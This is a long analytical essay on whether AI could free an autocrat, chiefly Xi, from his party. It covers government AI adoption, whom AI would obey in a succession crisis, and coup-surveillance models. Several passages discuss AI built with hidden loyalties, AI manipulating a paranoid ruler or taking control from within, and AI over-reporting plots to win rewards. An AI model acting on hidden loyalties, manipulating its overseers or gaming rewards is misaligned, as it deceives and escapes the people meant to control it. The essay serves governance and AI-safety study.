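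A ruler who still needs generals and provincial leaders therefore has a reason to leave the party some real control over appointments. That reason disappears if he no longer needs anyone. Between the two thresholds in the model, he would still want his allies' willing help but might no longer be able to win it with promises.

Parties also settle disputes. Under an AI-run administration, generals, provinces and state companies would still compete for money, and the losers would still be dangerous if they felt cheated. An AI system could propose a division of the budget faster than any committee, but the rivals would have to trust whoever controlled it, and they might not want a very powerful referee. Egorov and Sonin describe a study by Guriev and Sonin of business oligarchs who would all gain from a leader who could stop them preying on one another, but who preferred a weak leader because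 a strong one could take their property. For the same reason, members of a ruling elite might prefer a slow committee on which they had seats to a fast AI system that the ruler controlled.

Replacing officials would not solve the problem of succession either. A ruler needs a loyal successor, because the successor may later decide what happens to him and his family. But an heir who is given power may use it to depose the ruler. This crown prince problem would remain, and many aging dictators have put off giving an heir any power. Egorov and Sonin name the leaders of Egypt, Libya and Zimbabwe among those whose succession plans failed. They think an institutionalized ruling party does solve the problem.

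Forethought raises the possibility that AI could keep pursuing a ruler's goals far into the future. Even if this removed the need for an heir, some of the people living under those systems after his death would want to take control. A ruler who wanted his family to be safe might prefer to leave behind a party with its own reasons to keep the peace.

A ruler can keep a party to hand out rewards and settle disputes without letting it limit him, much as Xi has done. For an orderly succession, though, senior members must also be able to agree on a new leader and get the army to accept him. If they can do that when the ruler dies, they may also be able to replace him while he is alive.

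## How much of a party's administrative work AI can do

The argument's second premise is that AI can supply whatever officials have been able to withhold from a ruler. If that is their work, governments have already begun to test the premise. A party bureaucracy handles cases and paperwork, passes orders down, reports conditions up, chooses and promotes officials, and sends people to mobilize the population face to face. By late 2026, AI was doing some of the paperwork and helping to route orders and gather reports. There was little public evidence of AI choosing officials, and people still did nearly all the face-to-face work.

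### Language models in Chinese local government

Chinese local governments adopted language models quickly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By early February, Longgang district in Shenzhen had connected R1 to its systems to help more than 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Futian, another Shenzhen district, then introduced 70 "AI employees" for 240 kinds of task, including processing documents, managing emergencies and attracting investment. China Daily named Guangzhou, Hohhot, Ganzhou and Wuxi among the other cities using AI in their administration.

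Accounts of Futian's results differ. Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees and first national AI goverance regulations* (2025) reported that the systems were more than 95 percent accurate at correcting the format of documents. People's Daily's *AI technology boosts efficiency of government services in China* (2025) gave the same figure for document processing as a whole, and added that processing times had fallen by up to 90 percent. The accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well AI handles difficult work, because it came from the district itself and may cover only formatting, which is much easier than getting a document's content right.

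Global Times called the systems "AI public servants," but Human Resources Online reported that they cannot make decisions independently and that each has a human supervisor who is fully responsible for what it does.

In March 2025 the Xiamen City Data Administration (2025) published a list of 110 uses of AI that city and district departments wanted, with phone numbers for companies to call. The list shows where officials thought they needed help rather than what AI was already doing. The police wanted software to transcribe emergency calls and pick out the location. The industry bureau wanted a model to check for duplicate projects, and the civil affairs bureau wanted one to spot misuse of welfare money. The center that tests the city's grain and oil wanted help with handling corrosive liquids.

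Some districts have since moved from chatbots to agents. In Wuhan's Qiaokou district, an agent made by Baidu sorts residents' complaints, drafts standard replies to them, and creates and sends work orders, according to Xinhua's *에이전트 도입 가속화…산업 현장에 진출하는 ‘디지털 직원’* (2026).

China's national government has encouraged all this. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy, issued in August 2025, aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Those targets cover the whole economy. The policy also calls for using AI throughout the handling of paperwork for government services, but sets no numerical target for that.

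More detailed rules followed in October 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the state planning commission, list 13 uses in government. They range from answering the public's questions and drafting documents to predicting disasters and recommending how law enforcement officers should handle a case. AI must keep a "supportive" role, and offices must label its output, warn users about its limits and regularly audit its logs. County governments should normally use the models of the government above them rather than build their own.

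The safeguards are looser than the word "supportive" suggests. Offices must have a system for reviewing the answers AI gives the public, but the guidelines list manual review as only one method, along with automatic controls and having several models check one another. The guidelines also warn against "digital formalism," meaning digital work done for show, such as forcing staff to use unhelpful systems or collecting the same data twice.

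### Plans in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has set a bolder target for using AI in government than China has. It is a federation of seven monarchies with no political parties, so its plans can show how far rulers without a ruling party want to automate. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that agentic AI would transform half of the federal government's sectors, services and processes within two years (Gokulan 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). The cabinet also aims to halve the time government operations take.

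ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reported that the program extends to policymaking and strategy, but one of the program's leaders summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables." It is also unclear what would count as half. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) describes the target as moving half of operations to models "supported by" agentic AI. A department could meet that target while its officials still made every decision.

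Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, is spending $3.5 billion on its own plan for what it calls an "AI-native" government (Rashid 2026, *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*). A partnership with OpenAI is supposed to cut processing times from days to minutes, and the emirate wants AI agents to become part of its workforce (Essaid 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*).

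Abu Dhabi's first pilot covers food imports. Under the new framework, AI checks routine cases against government rules and returns decisions linked to the exact clauses, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026). In the pilot, though, officials still make the final decision on every application, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026). Abu Dhabi has no ruling party to consider, yet it still started with a narrow, rule-bound task and kept people in charge.

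### Whether any posts have gone

There are no public reports of a Chinese party or state post being cut because of AI. This is only weak evidence that none has been, because an office that doesn't replace a retiring clerk rarely announces it. A researcher quoted by China Daily in early 2025 worried about possible job losses but did not cite any.

Official policy tends to discourage visible job cuts. Under the State Council's plan, officials are to promote AI agents in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and to steer investment toward uses of AI that create jobs. The UAE plans to train more than 80,000 federal employees to use agentic AI, and neither Gokulan nor Ata mentions any layoffs.

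The number of officials is a poor measure of automation, because a ruler who uses government jobs to secure loyalty may keep the staff after AI has taken over much of their work. A better measure is which tasks people still have to do.

### Five kinds of party work

The second column of this table describes documented uses of AI, mostly in China. The last two columns are judgments about AI systems somewhat better than those of late 2026, assuming no capable robots.

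| Work | What AI does now | What it could plausibly do | What would still need a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases and paperwork | Fills in forms, drafts documents, checks applications | Decide most routine cases from start to finish | Unusual cases, appeals and taking the blame for mistakes |
| Passing orders down | Sorts incoming work and sends it to the right office | Turn a central order into a plan for each county and check progress daily | Making a reluctant subordinate comply |
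| Reporting conditions up | Sorts complaints, monitors cameras and sensors | Compare every county's reports with independent records | Learning what people won't put in writing |
| Choosing and promoting officials | No documented use found | Read every personnel file and rank the candidates | Judging loyalty and striking the bargains behind appointments |
| Mobilizing people face to face | Answers questions, gives reminders, tells staff where to go | Hold a separate conversation with every household by phone | Persuading, helping or forcing people on the spot |

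AI could probably take over much of the work of passing orders down, since many middle-ranking officials spend their time rewriting instructions from above for the level below. But delivering an order does not ensure that anyone carries it out. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes an evaluation of software that a tax department used to find fraudulent firms. Even after inspectors confirmed that firms did not exist, the department was slow and inconsistent in acting against them because it had no clear process for following up. Chinese local officials who only pretend to comply would be a harder problem, since they might want the follow-up to fail.

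None of the 13 uses in the Chinese guidelines involves choosing or promoting officials. Party personnel departments work in secret, so this doesn't prove that they avoid AI. The guidelines forbid offices from putting state secrets into unclassified models and call for caution in classified systems, so adoption in these departments may well be both slower and harder to see.

AI could nevertheless change this work greatly. The Central Committee cut the list of posts it controlled in 1984 partly because it could not examine thousands of cases in detail. A model that read every file could remove that limit, and the center could take back appointments it had left to the provinces. This would strengthen whoever controlled the list without any official losing his job. But the model would rely on files whose authors may have been dishonest, and a promotion often settles a bargain between factions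 that no file records.

Work done in person is the furthest from automation. In Suqian, a city in Jiangsu province, AI assistants answer residents' questions about schools and social security, but they pass complaints and suggestions to "grid workers," who each look after a small area. In Fuyang, in Anhui province, cameras detect unauthorized street vendors and loudspeakers broadcast requests to move. If the vendors stay, the system sends an officer. People's Daily's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026) describes both systems, as well as a flood-control app that a local official in Beijing's Miyun district built with AI for just over 20 yuan, about three dollars. The app tracks rainfall, places at risk and the relocation of residents, but someone still has to persuade reluctant residents to leave their homes.

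### A clerk's decision and an official's discretion

Abu Dhabi's food pilot automates the kind of decision a clerk makes, in this case whether a shipment has the certificate the rules require. Two competent clerks with the same file should reach the same answer, and a supervisor can check their answer against the rules.

An official has discretion when the rules allow more than one answer. Suppose a county party secretary has money for one road and two villages qualify for it. He may weigh the number of residents, the state of the old roads and which village head has been more helpful. Both villages know he could have chosen either one, so the winner owes him a favor. An importer doesn't owe a favor to a clerk who approves a license because the rules require it.

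Bullock and colleagues use two older ideas to explain what AI can do with each kind of decision. One, "artificial discretion", sorts government AI into three groups: systems that produce or simplify data, help people decide, or decide alone. Researchers developed this framework for limited AI, which is suited to deciding alone only when the decision is clear, repeatable and fairly simple.

The other idea is the "artificial bureaucrat," an AI agent that uses judgment across many complex tasks and fills a whole role in an organization. Bullock and colleagues expect this from artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches roughly the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They imagine a policy analyst's job divided among several agents. One reads the regulations, another checks court cases and a third contacts outsiders for data, and a human administrator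 approves or rejects the result. Many civil servants would move to supervising such agents, while people might keep tasks such as in-person welfare assessments and delicate diplomacy.

At the time, they found no agents in the US government's list of its AI uses that completed varied and complex tasks on their own. The Wuhan agent, which takes a complaint through several steps, has gone a little further. But sorting a complaint about a broken streetlight takes far less judgment than deciding which neighborhood gets new streetlights.

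Governments tend to automate the simplest tasks, which are not always the most important. Bullock and colleagues give the example of the US tax agency, whose software automatically opens audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners. The software targets them partly because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. Audits of the rich, whose returns are more complicated, have largely not been automated in this way.

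This matters for premise 2 because officials' political power probably comes mostly from discretion. If software replaced all of a party secretary's clerks, he could still decide where a road goes, and he might even be stronger because fewer subordinates could obstruct him. In the earlier calculation, a fraction *w* of other people's power rested on office work. If most of that fraction comes from choosing whom to promote and where to spend money, having AI do the paperwork it handles today barely affects it.

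However, officials can lose discretion even if AI doesn't replace them. American drivers often roll through stop signs at empty intersections, and the police can let them. When Tesla's driving software copied the habit, regulators had the company recall it in 2022. Officials find it harder to overlook some breaches of a rule once a machine makes every breach visible. A Fuyang officer may want to leave an elderly vegetable seller alone, but he now has to account for the case he was assigned.

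Officials can also lose discretion in practice while formally keeping it. A supervisor who has to review 480 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, so he will probably approve nearly all of them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six government AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China, and found that human oversight could become meaningless when the people using a system did not follow the required procedures. Most of these were surveillance and policing systems, so this may happen less often in an ordinary office. But if Futian's AI employees really do cut processing times by 90 percent, their supervisors can't be spending long on each document.

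### What officials and citizens hide

A ruler who uses AI to read reports still depends on the honesty of the people who write them. In a dictatorship, people hide what they think and officials hide what goes wrong, so AI that learns from their records will learn many of the falsehoods in them. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that this problem will persist however good the technology becomes.

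Local officials report the numbers they expect to please their superiors. They leave out protests when the leadership demands stability and exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. By comparing reports, AI could catch a county whose figures differ suspiciously from those of its neighbors, but not a lie that every county told in the same way. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that a computer's output can make bad data look authoritative, so leaders may become more confident without becoming better informed.

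AI could also make false reports easier to write. Chinese officials already keep extensive records to protect themselves, and the guidelines encourage them to use AI for drafting. Officials in a township that has carried out no safety inspections could use it to produce convincing records of fifty in an afternoon.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's "zero-covid" policy. For nearly three years, local officials enforced strict lockdowns, and a green, yellow or red health code determined whether a person could travel or enter public places. In 2022, after a scandal at rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to protest. Anyone relying on the health codes would have mistaken depositors who wanted their money back for people who might spread disease.

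That November, protests against the restrictions broke out in several cities, with people holding up blank sheets of paper. On December 7 the government announced its broadest easing of the rules since the start of the pandemic. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that surveillance had encouraged people to pretend to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. A ruler who sees widespread obedience can then misjudge how angry people are.

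The protests fit this argument but don't prove that Beijing was surprised by them. Its leaders may have known that people were angry but misjudged how much more the public would accept, and economic strain also pushed them to change course. The Henan case is better evidence because it shows how the data became false. Somebody with access to the system entered a false status for political reasons, and a more capable AI using that entry would have started with the same error.

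Anastasopoulos and Lian's statistical argument is less convincing, because it depends on the error rate, which better AI might reduce. If a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so roughly one alarm in a thousand will be right. They say that no amount of processing power can change this. But if the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, there would be about ten false alarms alongside the ten real threats.

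Their other two reasons for doubt concern whether AI could ever become that accurate. Officials distort the data that a system works from, and citizens who know what it looks for change their behavior by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or meeting in person. Having people check the alarms would prevent some injustices, but it would bring back the slow bureaucracy that AI was supposed to replace.

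### Records that officials do not write

AI can check officials' reports against other evidence, though. Satellites can photograph a reservoir, electricity meters can show whether a factory is running, and payment records can show whether a poor family received its subsidy. The Chinese guidelines already suggest combining satellite images with ground sensors to predict disasters, and using drones and cameras to inspect bridges, gas pipes and drains. Until now, few governments have had enough people to compare such records with every report from every county.

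Independent records could also have exposed the Henan deception. A red code should have had a medical reason, such as a positive test or contact with an infected person. If many depositors of the same banks had red codes without one, a system with access to the health codes, the records of tests and contacts, and the banks' customer lists could have detected the pattern. Someone in Beijing would still have had to want this checked.

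Residents' complaints are another source of information, and language models can now read far more of them than a complaints office could. But the systems in Wuhan and Suqian send complaints to local staff, who may be the people at fault. The center would learn more if it received the original messages before local officials could delete or reclassify them.

Officials would adapt to this too. They could put a pollution sensor beside a park, or leave the lights on in an empty factory if they knew that Beijing measured activity from space. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it. Still, faking a reservoir, a power bill and thousands of payments at once is harder than changing one number in a report. Officials who had influence because only they knew the state of their province would probably lose some of that influence.

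AI's advantage is greatest in tracking physical things and money. Sensors can show that a reservoir is full, but not whether farmers blame the party for the water they didn't get, or whether the county secretary would support a different leader. A ruler can look for clues in people's messages and movements, but people who fear him have good reason to be careful about both. He would still depend for much of this knowledge on people who talk to the farmers and the secretary and can choose what to tell him.

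## Who would command the AI: the ruler, the party or its operators

Suppose AI runs most of China's administration, and the Central Committee votes to remove the general secretary, but he refuses to leave. He orders the AI to ignore the vote, keep the announcement off the news, continue sending him the daily reports and lock his opponents out of their office computers. The third premise, that the AI would answer to the ruler and not to the party, implies that it would obey.

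Until now, people have decided whom to obey in such a crisis, as Zhukov and Serov did in 1957. With AI, whoever sets up the system makes much of that decision in advance. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson argues that a country that automates its government and army also determines which side the machines will support in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody has thought about it. Even AI that stopped working for both sides would affect the outcome, because it would not block whichever side had troops nearby.

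### AI that obeys the leader

Forethought calls an AI singularly loyal when it is unwaveringly loyal to one person or a small group. A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but an AI system's builders could make it loyal to him from the start.

Such AI would carry out the order in full. The newly elected general secretary would have a valid resolution but no way to send instructions to a province or pay a salary. His supporters would need soldiers, or somebody who could switch the system off. If the soldiers were still human, the generals could decide the outcome, so this AI would not make the old leader completely safe. But generals usually want to be on the winning side, and the old leader would still have a working government.

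AI's effect on a party's power to remove its leader depends largely on whether the AI obeys him personally or whoever holds his post. If it obeyed whoever was general secretary, it would start obeying his successor as soon as it registered the party's vote to replace him, and the old leader would lose his entire staff at once. That would make the vote more powerful than it has ever been. To protect himself from his party, a leader would need AI that kept obeying him after he lost his post, and he could hardly ask for that without revealing why.

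A ruler might get an AI loyal to him alone without asking for it. Forethought does not expect this by default, because many people would press for AI that follows laws and established rules. But it describes how an army in a hurry might train robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. A Chinese ministry could similarly tell its AI to follow the party's constitution and to follow Xi as the party's core. Those instructions would almost always agree, but if they conflicted over a vote to remove him, perhaps nobody would know beforehand which one the AI would follow.

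### AI that obeys party bodies

The party could instead build AI that takes orders from its official bodies under their written rules. This AI would check who had called the Central Committee's meeting, how many members had attended and how they had voted. If the vote to replace the leader was valid, the AI would refuse the old leader's order and start working for the new leader.

AI that stopped working for a leader on the day his term ended would be an outside enforcer of party rules. Fewsmith finds that China lacks an outside enforcer, and party rules have never had one like this.

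The leader's colleagues could also use AI to monitor him. The KGB reported to Khrushchev first, but AI could send every report to all Politburo members at the same time, show them how he had spent the budget, and warn them when he issued an order they had not discussed. However, the warnings would help only if his colleagues could still remove him, and he would have a strong reason to get the warnings turned off.

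The party would also have to decide in advance which body has the last word. The two sides in the 1957 crisis disagreed about which body did, so if such an AI had existed then, its designers' choice would have settled the crisis.

A general secretary who controlled the Politburo could also have it expel his opponents in the weeks before a plenum vote, as it expelled Zhang Youxia. AI that followed the rules would then lock the expelled members out of the building. It would also have accepted the end of the presidential term limit in 2018, because the legislature followed the correct procedure.

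An AI that strictly obeys the rules can protect a dangerous man from his colleagues. In 1953, AI guards that enforced the party's rules might have turned Zhukov and his officers away from the Kremlin when they came to arrest Beria. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a similar worry about democracies, noting that the United States began with an illegal breakaway from Britain. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of law-following AI might lock in too much.

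AI of this kind would therefore strengthen any limits a party had written down. That would have mattered a great deal in Mexico but much less in China, where the most powerful posts had no written term limit.

### AI that depends on its operators

The engineers who maintain the AI may also be able to change whom it obeys. If so, the leader would depend on them to carry out his order to ignore the vote. They could comply, or they could claim a technical fault and, like some members of the Central Committee in 1957, wait to see who was winning. If the committee's supporters reached the data center first, the engineers might turn the AI against the leader.

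This is a serious objection to the idea that AI would free a ruler from depending on other people, since he may just depend on technicians instead of officials. A few hundred engineers are easier to watch and pay than millions of officials, and they have no votes in the Central Committee and no support from the provinces. But a small group can agree on a plan more easily than a large one, and if Kaire is right about free riding, each member would also have less reason to leave the risk to others.

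Forethought expects that AI could eventually replace the engineers who develop it, which might leave only a few senior people with access to the best systems. The ruler would then depend on the heads of the firms or ministries involved, unless he controlled the systems himself. Davidson told AXRP that company leaders already use this kind of control on a small scale. He gave the example of Elon Musk, who he said had changed the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it would promote political views Musk liked.

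Operators could also build AI that seemed to serve the government but had a hidden loyalty to someone else. In an April 2025 report, Forethought judged that doing this to a prominent system without anyone noticing would be very difficult at the time, but that advances in AI would make it much easier. A ruler would probably have to rely on technical experts to check for hidden loyalties, and some of those experts might be the people he was worried about. The Central Committee would have the same problem with AI that was supposed to obey the committee's rules.

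### Rules against singular loyalty where the ruler controls the law

Forethought proposes several rules to keep AI from serving one person's bid for power:

- AI should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it.
- No one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders should pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a veto for judges.
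- Armed forces should develop military AI using systems from more than one independent supplier.
- Government AI should not serve partisan interests.

These proposals are meant for democracies, though according to the paper, many of the principles probably apply more widely. The paper also includes the caveat that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on his way to seizing power.

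The rule about following the law is probably the least useful in a dictatorship, because a ruler who can change the law can make almost any order lawful before he gives it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's warning that the law can "legalise what to all intents and purposes remains arbitrary action." The ban on serving partisan interests makes little sense where one party runs the state by design.

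Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that an AI could follow the ruling it predicts the Supreme Court's judges would make in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, judges who had joined a coup could get the AI to support it. The closest equivalent in a party-state might be to predict how the Central Committee would vote if its members were not afraid. An AI might make a reasonable guess, but a ruler whom the members feared would not install an AI that acted on it.

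Dividing control of the AI looks more promising, because it does not need an independent court. If any change to whom the AI obeyed needed the approval of four of the seven members of the Standing Committee, a leader who wanted it to obey him alone would have to persuade three colleagues. Stalin's heirs might well have agreed to something like this in 1953, when they were all afraid that one of them would take control. Such a rule would restrain the leader much less in China today, where Xi's associates fill the Standing Committee. A leader's colleagues would have to insist on the rule while they could still remove him, and preferably before AI ran much of the government.

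Forethought hopes that even powerful people will support safeguards because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This is a good reason in a democracy, or in a ruling committee whose members are roughly equal, but not in an established dictatorship, where everybody knows that the ruler would benefit from AI that is loyal to one person.

Using several suppliers has a similar weakness. Davidson's example in the AXRP interview is a robot that one company's AI controls and another company's AI can shut down. This protects against a hidden loyalty in either system, but not against a ruler who can give orders to both companies.

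### China's AI industry and a new elite

China's party-state already has considerable influence over its AI companies. The Cyberspace Administration controls a fund that owns small "golden share" stakes in technology firms including ByteDance, according to Asia Society. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the same agency has made companies submit their models for testing, with many questions about politically sensitive subjects and Xi himself. Companies must also filter sensitive content from the data they use to train chatbots, according to a newspaper report carried by Magzter. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, expects that if China succeeds in building artificial general intelligence, the resulting models would be tied to party-state governance.

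These measures mainly cover what models tell the public. A model could answer every question about Xi correctly and still not be designed to handle opposite orders from Xi and the Central Committee. A test for that situation would be awkward to write, since it would mean admitting that the two might disagree.

Kaire has suggested that AI could strengthen Xi regardless of who commands it. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) argues that new sources of wealth or influence let autocrats bring in new allies and weaken established elites. China's government promotes AI firms that fit Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If those who succeed owe their success to Xi, they could become an alternative base of support and give him more freedom in dealing with senior officials.

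Kaire's example of closer control is the Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body announced in March 2023 and led by one of Xi's closest allies. Asia Society supports part of this account, finding that the reforms significantly weakened the cabinet's role in technology policy relative to the party apparatus under Xi.

But Xi does not run this commission himself, though he runs many others. Its head is Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Standing Committee. Zheng, reporting on the appointment for the South China Morning Post, took it as a sign that Xi was delegating more power. *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (Goodrich, 2024), an article for the research institute IGCC, attributes the choice to Xi's wish for somebody with a deep knowledge of science and technology. These readings could all be true, since a leader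 can delegate to a man who is both loyal and well informed. Ding was still speaking for the leadership on AI in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026).

Kaire cautions that nobody yet knows how far AI is producing a new elite of this kind, and gives no example of AI executives helping Xi against established officials. The executives' dependence on Xi might also fade. The government can easily punish a company that sells a chatbot, but punishing one that runs the tax offices could stop the state from collecting taxes.

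### AI that misleads or steers its ruler

The AI might not be loyal to anyone. Veitch argues that authoritarian states control people through threats and through virtues such as loyalty and sacrifice, neither of which works on software. A state cannot imprison an AI agent or appeal to its honor, so "machine loyalty" would be only an imitation.

A ruler may not care about the difference if the imitation is reliable. He does not need to frighten a system that his engineers can retrain or switch off. Veitch's argument is more worrying when applied to autonomous agents that could copy themselves or move beyond the engineers' reach, because the ruler could then neither deter them with threats nor switch them off.

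The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks dictators should fear very capable AI because it would be a powerful subordinate they had no chance of controlling. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he points out that powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution. In his view, an AI could gain control of a country without overthrowing its dictator, because autocrats tend to be paranoid and it could easily learn to manipulate one.

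In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says he thinks democracies are safer because an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. A strong Politburo could give a dictator some of the same protection, since its members might notice that his information was wrong or his decisions had become strange. If he used AI to escape their control, he would also lose people who could tell him the AI was misleading him.

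The Roman evidence is about human subordinates, many of whom wanted power for themselves, so it does not show that AI would want anything. But Forethought warns that someone who seized power using AI with hidden goals might later lose that power to the AI. A milder version of Harari's argument applies even if the AI has no such goals. If a ruler rewarded the system whenever it reported a plot, it could learn to report more plots than existed, and he might purge loyal people as a result.

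These arguments give a ruler good reason to be cautious, but they do not help the party much. If the AI obeyed nobody, or controlled the ruler through what it told him, premise 3 would be false, but even then the Central Committee's vote might have no effect.

### AI that refuses to help

An AI system could also refuse the order because its developer had trained it to do so. The American company Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a published document that describes how they should behave. Like Forethought, it warns that AI could replace the people whose cooperation an illegitimate seizure of power requires. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. In the most severe and flagrant cases, the ban is absolute and no instruction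 can lift it.

Anthropic wants Claude to consider whether someone is using a fair process, faces meaningful checks and is acting openly. A leader who ordered an AI to ignore a valid Central Committee vote, hid the vote and kept his post would seem to fail on all three counts. Changing the law first might not help him, because Anthropic says Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. In this respect, Claude is meant to be harder for a ruler to use than an AI that simply follows the law.

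However, the Central Committee doesn't answer to voters or independent courts either. Claude might conclude that two unelected groups were fighting over power and that neither had much claim to its help. It might never see the whole order. A request to close 200 computer accounts looks like routine security work, and Anthropic accepts that Claude could unknowingly contribute to a harmful outcome. The absolute bans cover only Claude's own actions and don't require it to stop other people, so if it refused, the leader could give the job to a different system.

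The document sets out what Anthropic wants, which is not evidence of how Claude would behave in a real crisis. It says that if somebody steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, Claude should not treat the thieves as legitimate. But *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds it extremely unclear what Claude should do when the people in charge of it are illegitimate. An article in Lawfare objects to the name "constitution" because a real constitution protects people by limiting their ruler's power, and this document does not set out to do that.

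A state that can train its own models can train them without such refusals. Chinese local governments already use Chinese models, so a refusal by Claude would hardly inconvenience Beijing. It could matter more to a small dictatorship that rented its AI from a foreign company, at least until it found another supplier or adapted a publicly released model. A ruler who has his own model built avoids a foreign company's rules, but he has to trust the engineers who train it.

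## Whether AI monitoring stops officials from combining against a ruler

According to the monitoring argument, AI could stop officials from combining against a ruler even if it replaced none of them. It would only have to make it too dangerous to start conversations like Khrushchev's in 1953, when he sounded out the Presidium one member at a time.

### The price of a failed plot

In Boix and Svolik's model, monitoring would most naturally affect *r*, the punishment for allies who join a rebellion that fails. A ruler can punish only the rebels he identifies. If the penalty is a loss of 1 and he identifies one rebel in five, *r* is an expected loss of 0.2. If AI lets him identify all of them, *r* rises to 1, although the penalty is no harsher.

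Now take a ruler who has stopped paying his allies and who will fall if half of them desert (ρ∗ = 0.5). They bring him down if a challenger's offer is above ρ∗ × *r*, which here is half of *r*. If the offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the chance that they succeed is:

1 − *r*/4

This is 95 percent when *r* is 0.2 and 75 percent when *r* is 1. Perfect detection would make breaking a promise safer for the ruler, but he would still probably lose his post.

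The last column of the table shows how patient the ruler must be to keep his promises. It assumes that his allies hold 0.20 of all power, that one year in five is a crisis year, and that a committee lets the allies check the accounts.

| Expected punishment (*r*) | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | How much he must value next year, compared with this year, to keep his promises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | At least 25% as much |
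| 1 | 75% | At least 29% as much |
| 2 | 50% | At least 38% as much |
| 3 | 25% | At least 56% as much |
| 4 | 0 | He never keeps them |

A ruler who values next year a third as much as this year would keep his promises whether he could identify a fifth of the rebels or all of them. To be completely safe, he would need an *r* of 4, twice the best offer a challenger could make. Detection alone can't raise *r* that high, so he would have to make the penalty harsher, for instance by punishing rebels' families, as Stalin did without computers.

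Monitoring might also let a ruler take much of his officials' share of the proceeds while they could still remove him. In the model, a ruler can replace benefits with punishment, and Sania and colleagues note that AI makes surveillance cheaper. Raising *r* by 0.8 lets him cut his allies' benefits by 0.8 without making a rebellion more likely to succeed.

### Stopping a plot before it starts

So far, we have assumed that rebels are punished only if they lose. But police who overhear a plot can arrest an ally who has joined it, and he may die in custody before the coup succeeds. If we extend Boix and Svolik's model so that everyone who joins is punished whatever the outcome, the cutoff rises from half of *r* to all of it, and at an *r* of 1 the chance of success falls to 50 percent.

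The model also assumes that a challenger's offer reaches every ally. In practice, somebody has to carry it from person to person. Suppose a plot takes twelve conversations, each with an independent 2 percent chance of reaching the ruler. The plotters then have a 78 percent chance of finishing them undetected. If AI raises the risk to 20 percent per conversation, their chance falls to 7 percent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that monitoring does far more than the threat of later punishment to disrupt a plot while it is forming.

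Officials who can't speak openly will also find it harder to judge what a challenger is really offering. Boix and Svolik's full formula for the cutoff includes this uncertainty as ε (epsilon), the most that an ally's impression of the offer can be wrong:

θ∗ = ρ∗(*b* + *r*) + ε(2ρ∗ − 1)

If a ruler is strong enough that more than half of his allies must defect to remove him, greater uncertainty from secrecy or confusion raises the cutoff and protects him. If he is weaker and fewer than half must defect, it lowers the cutoff and can endanger him, because the allies who overestimate the offer may be enough to bring him down.

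Fixed retirement dates and scheduled congresses reduce officials' need to talk in secret, however closely the leader watches them. Monitoring would therefore matter least in a party with clear term rules and most in one like China's, where the leader no longer has a fixed retirement date and opponents would have to find one another privately.

### How many people a ruler has to watch

Relatively few people could remove a Chinese leader. The Central Committee has about 200 full members, and adding the main military commanders, security chiefs and their deputies might bring the total to 500. Assigning ten human agents to watch each of them would take 5,000 agents, which a large police state could easily afford. The cost of surveillance has therefore probably not protected plotters at the top.

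Human watchers can fail a ruler because they have their own interests, as the head of the KGB did when he sided with the plotters in 1964. AI would help a ruler most by replacing watchers who might keep quiet about what they heard, though this benefit depends on whom the AI obeys. AI's low cost matters more for monitoring the drivers, aides and battalion commanders whose help a plot may also need, since there are too many of them for human agents to follow.

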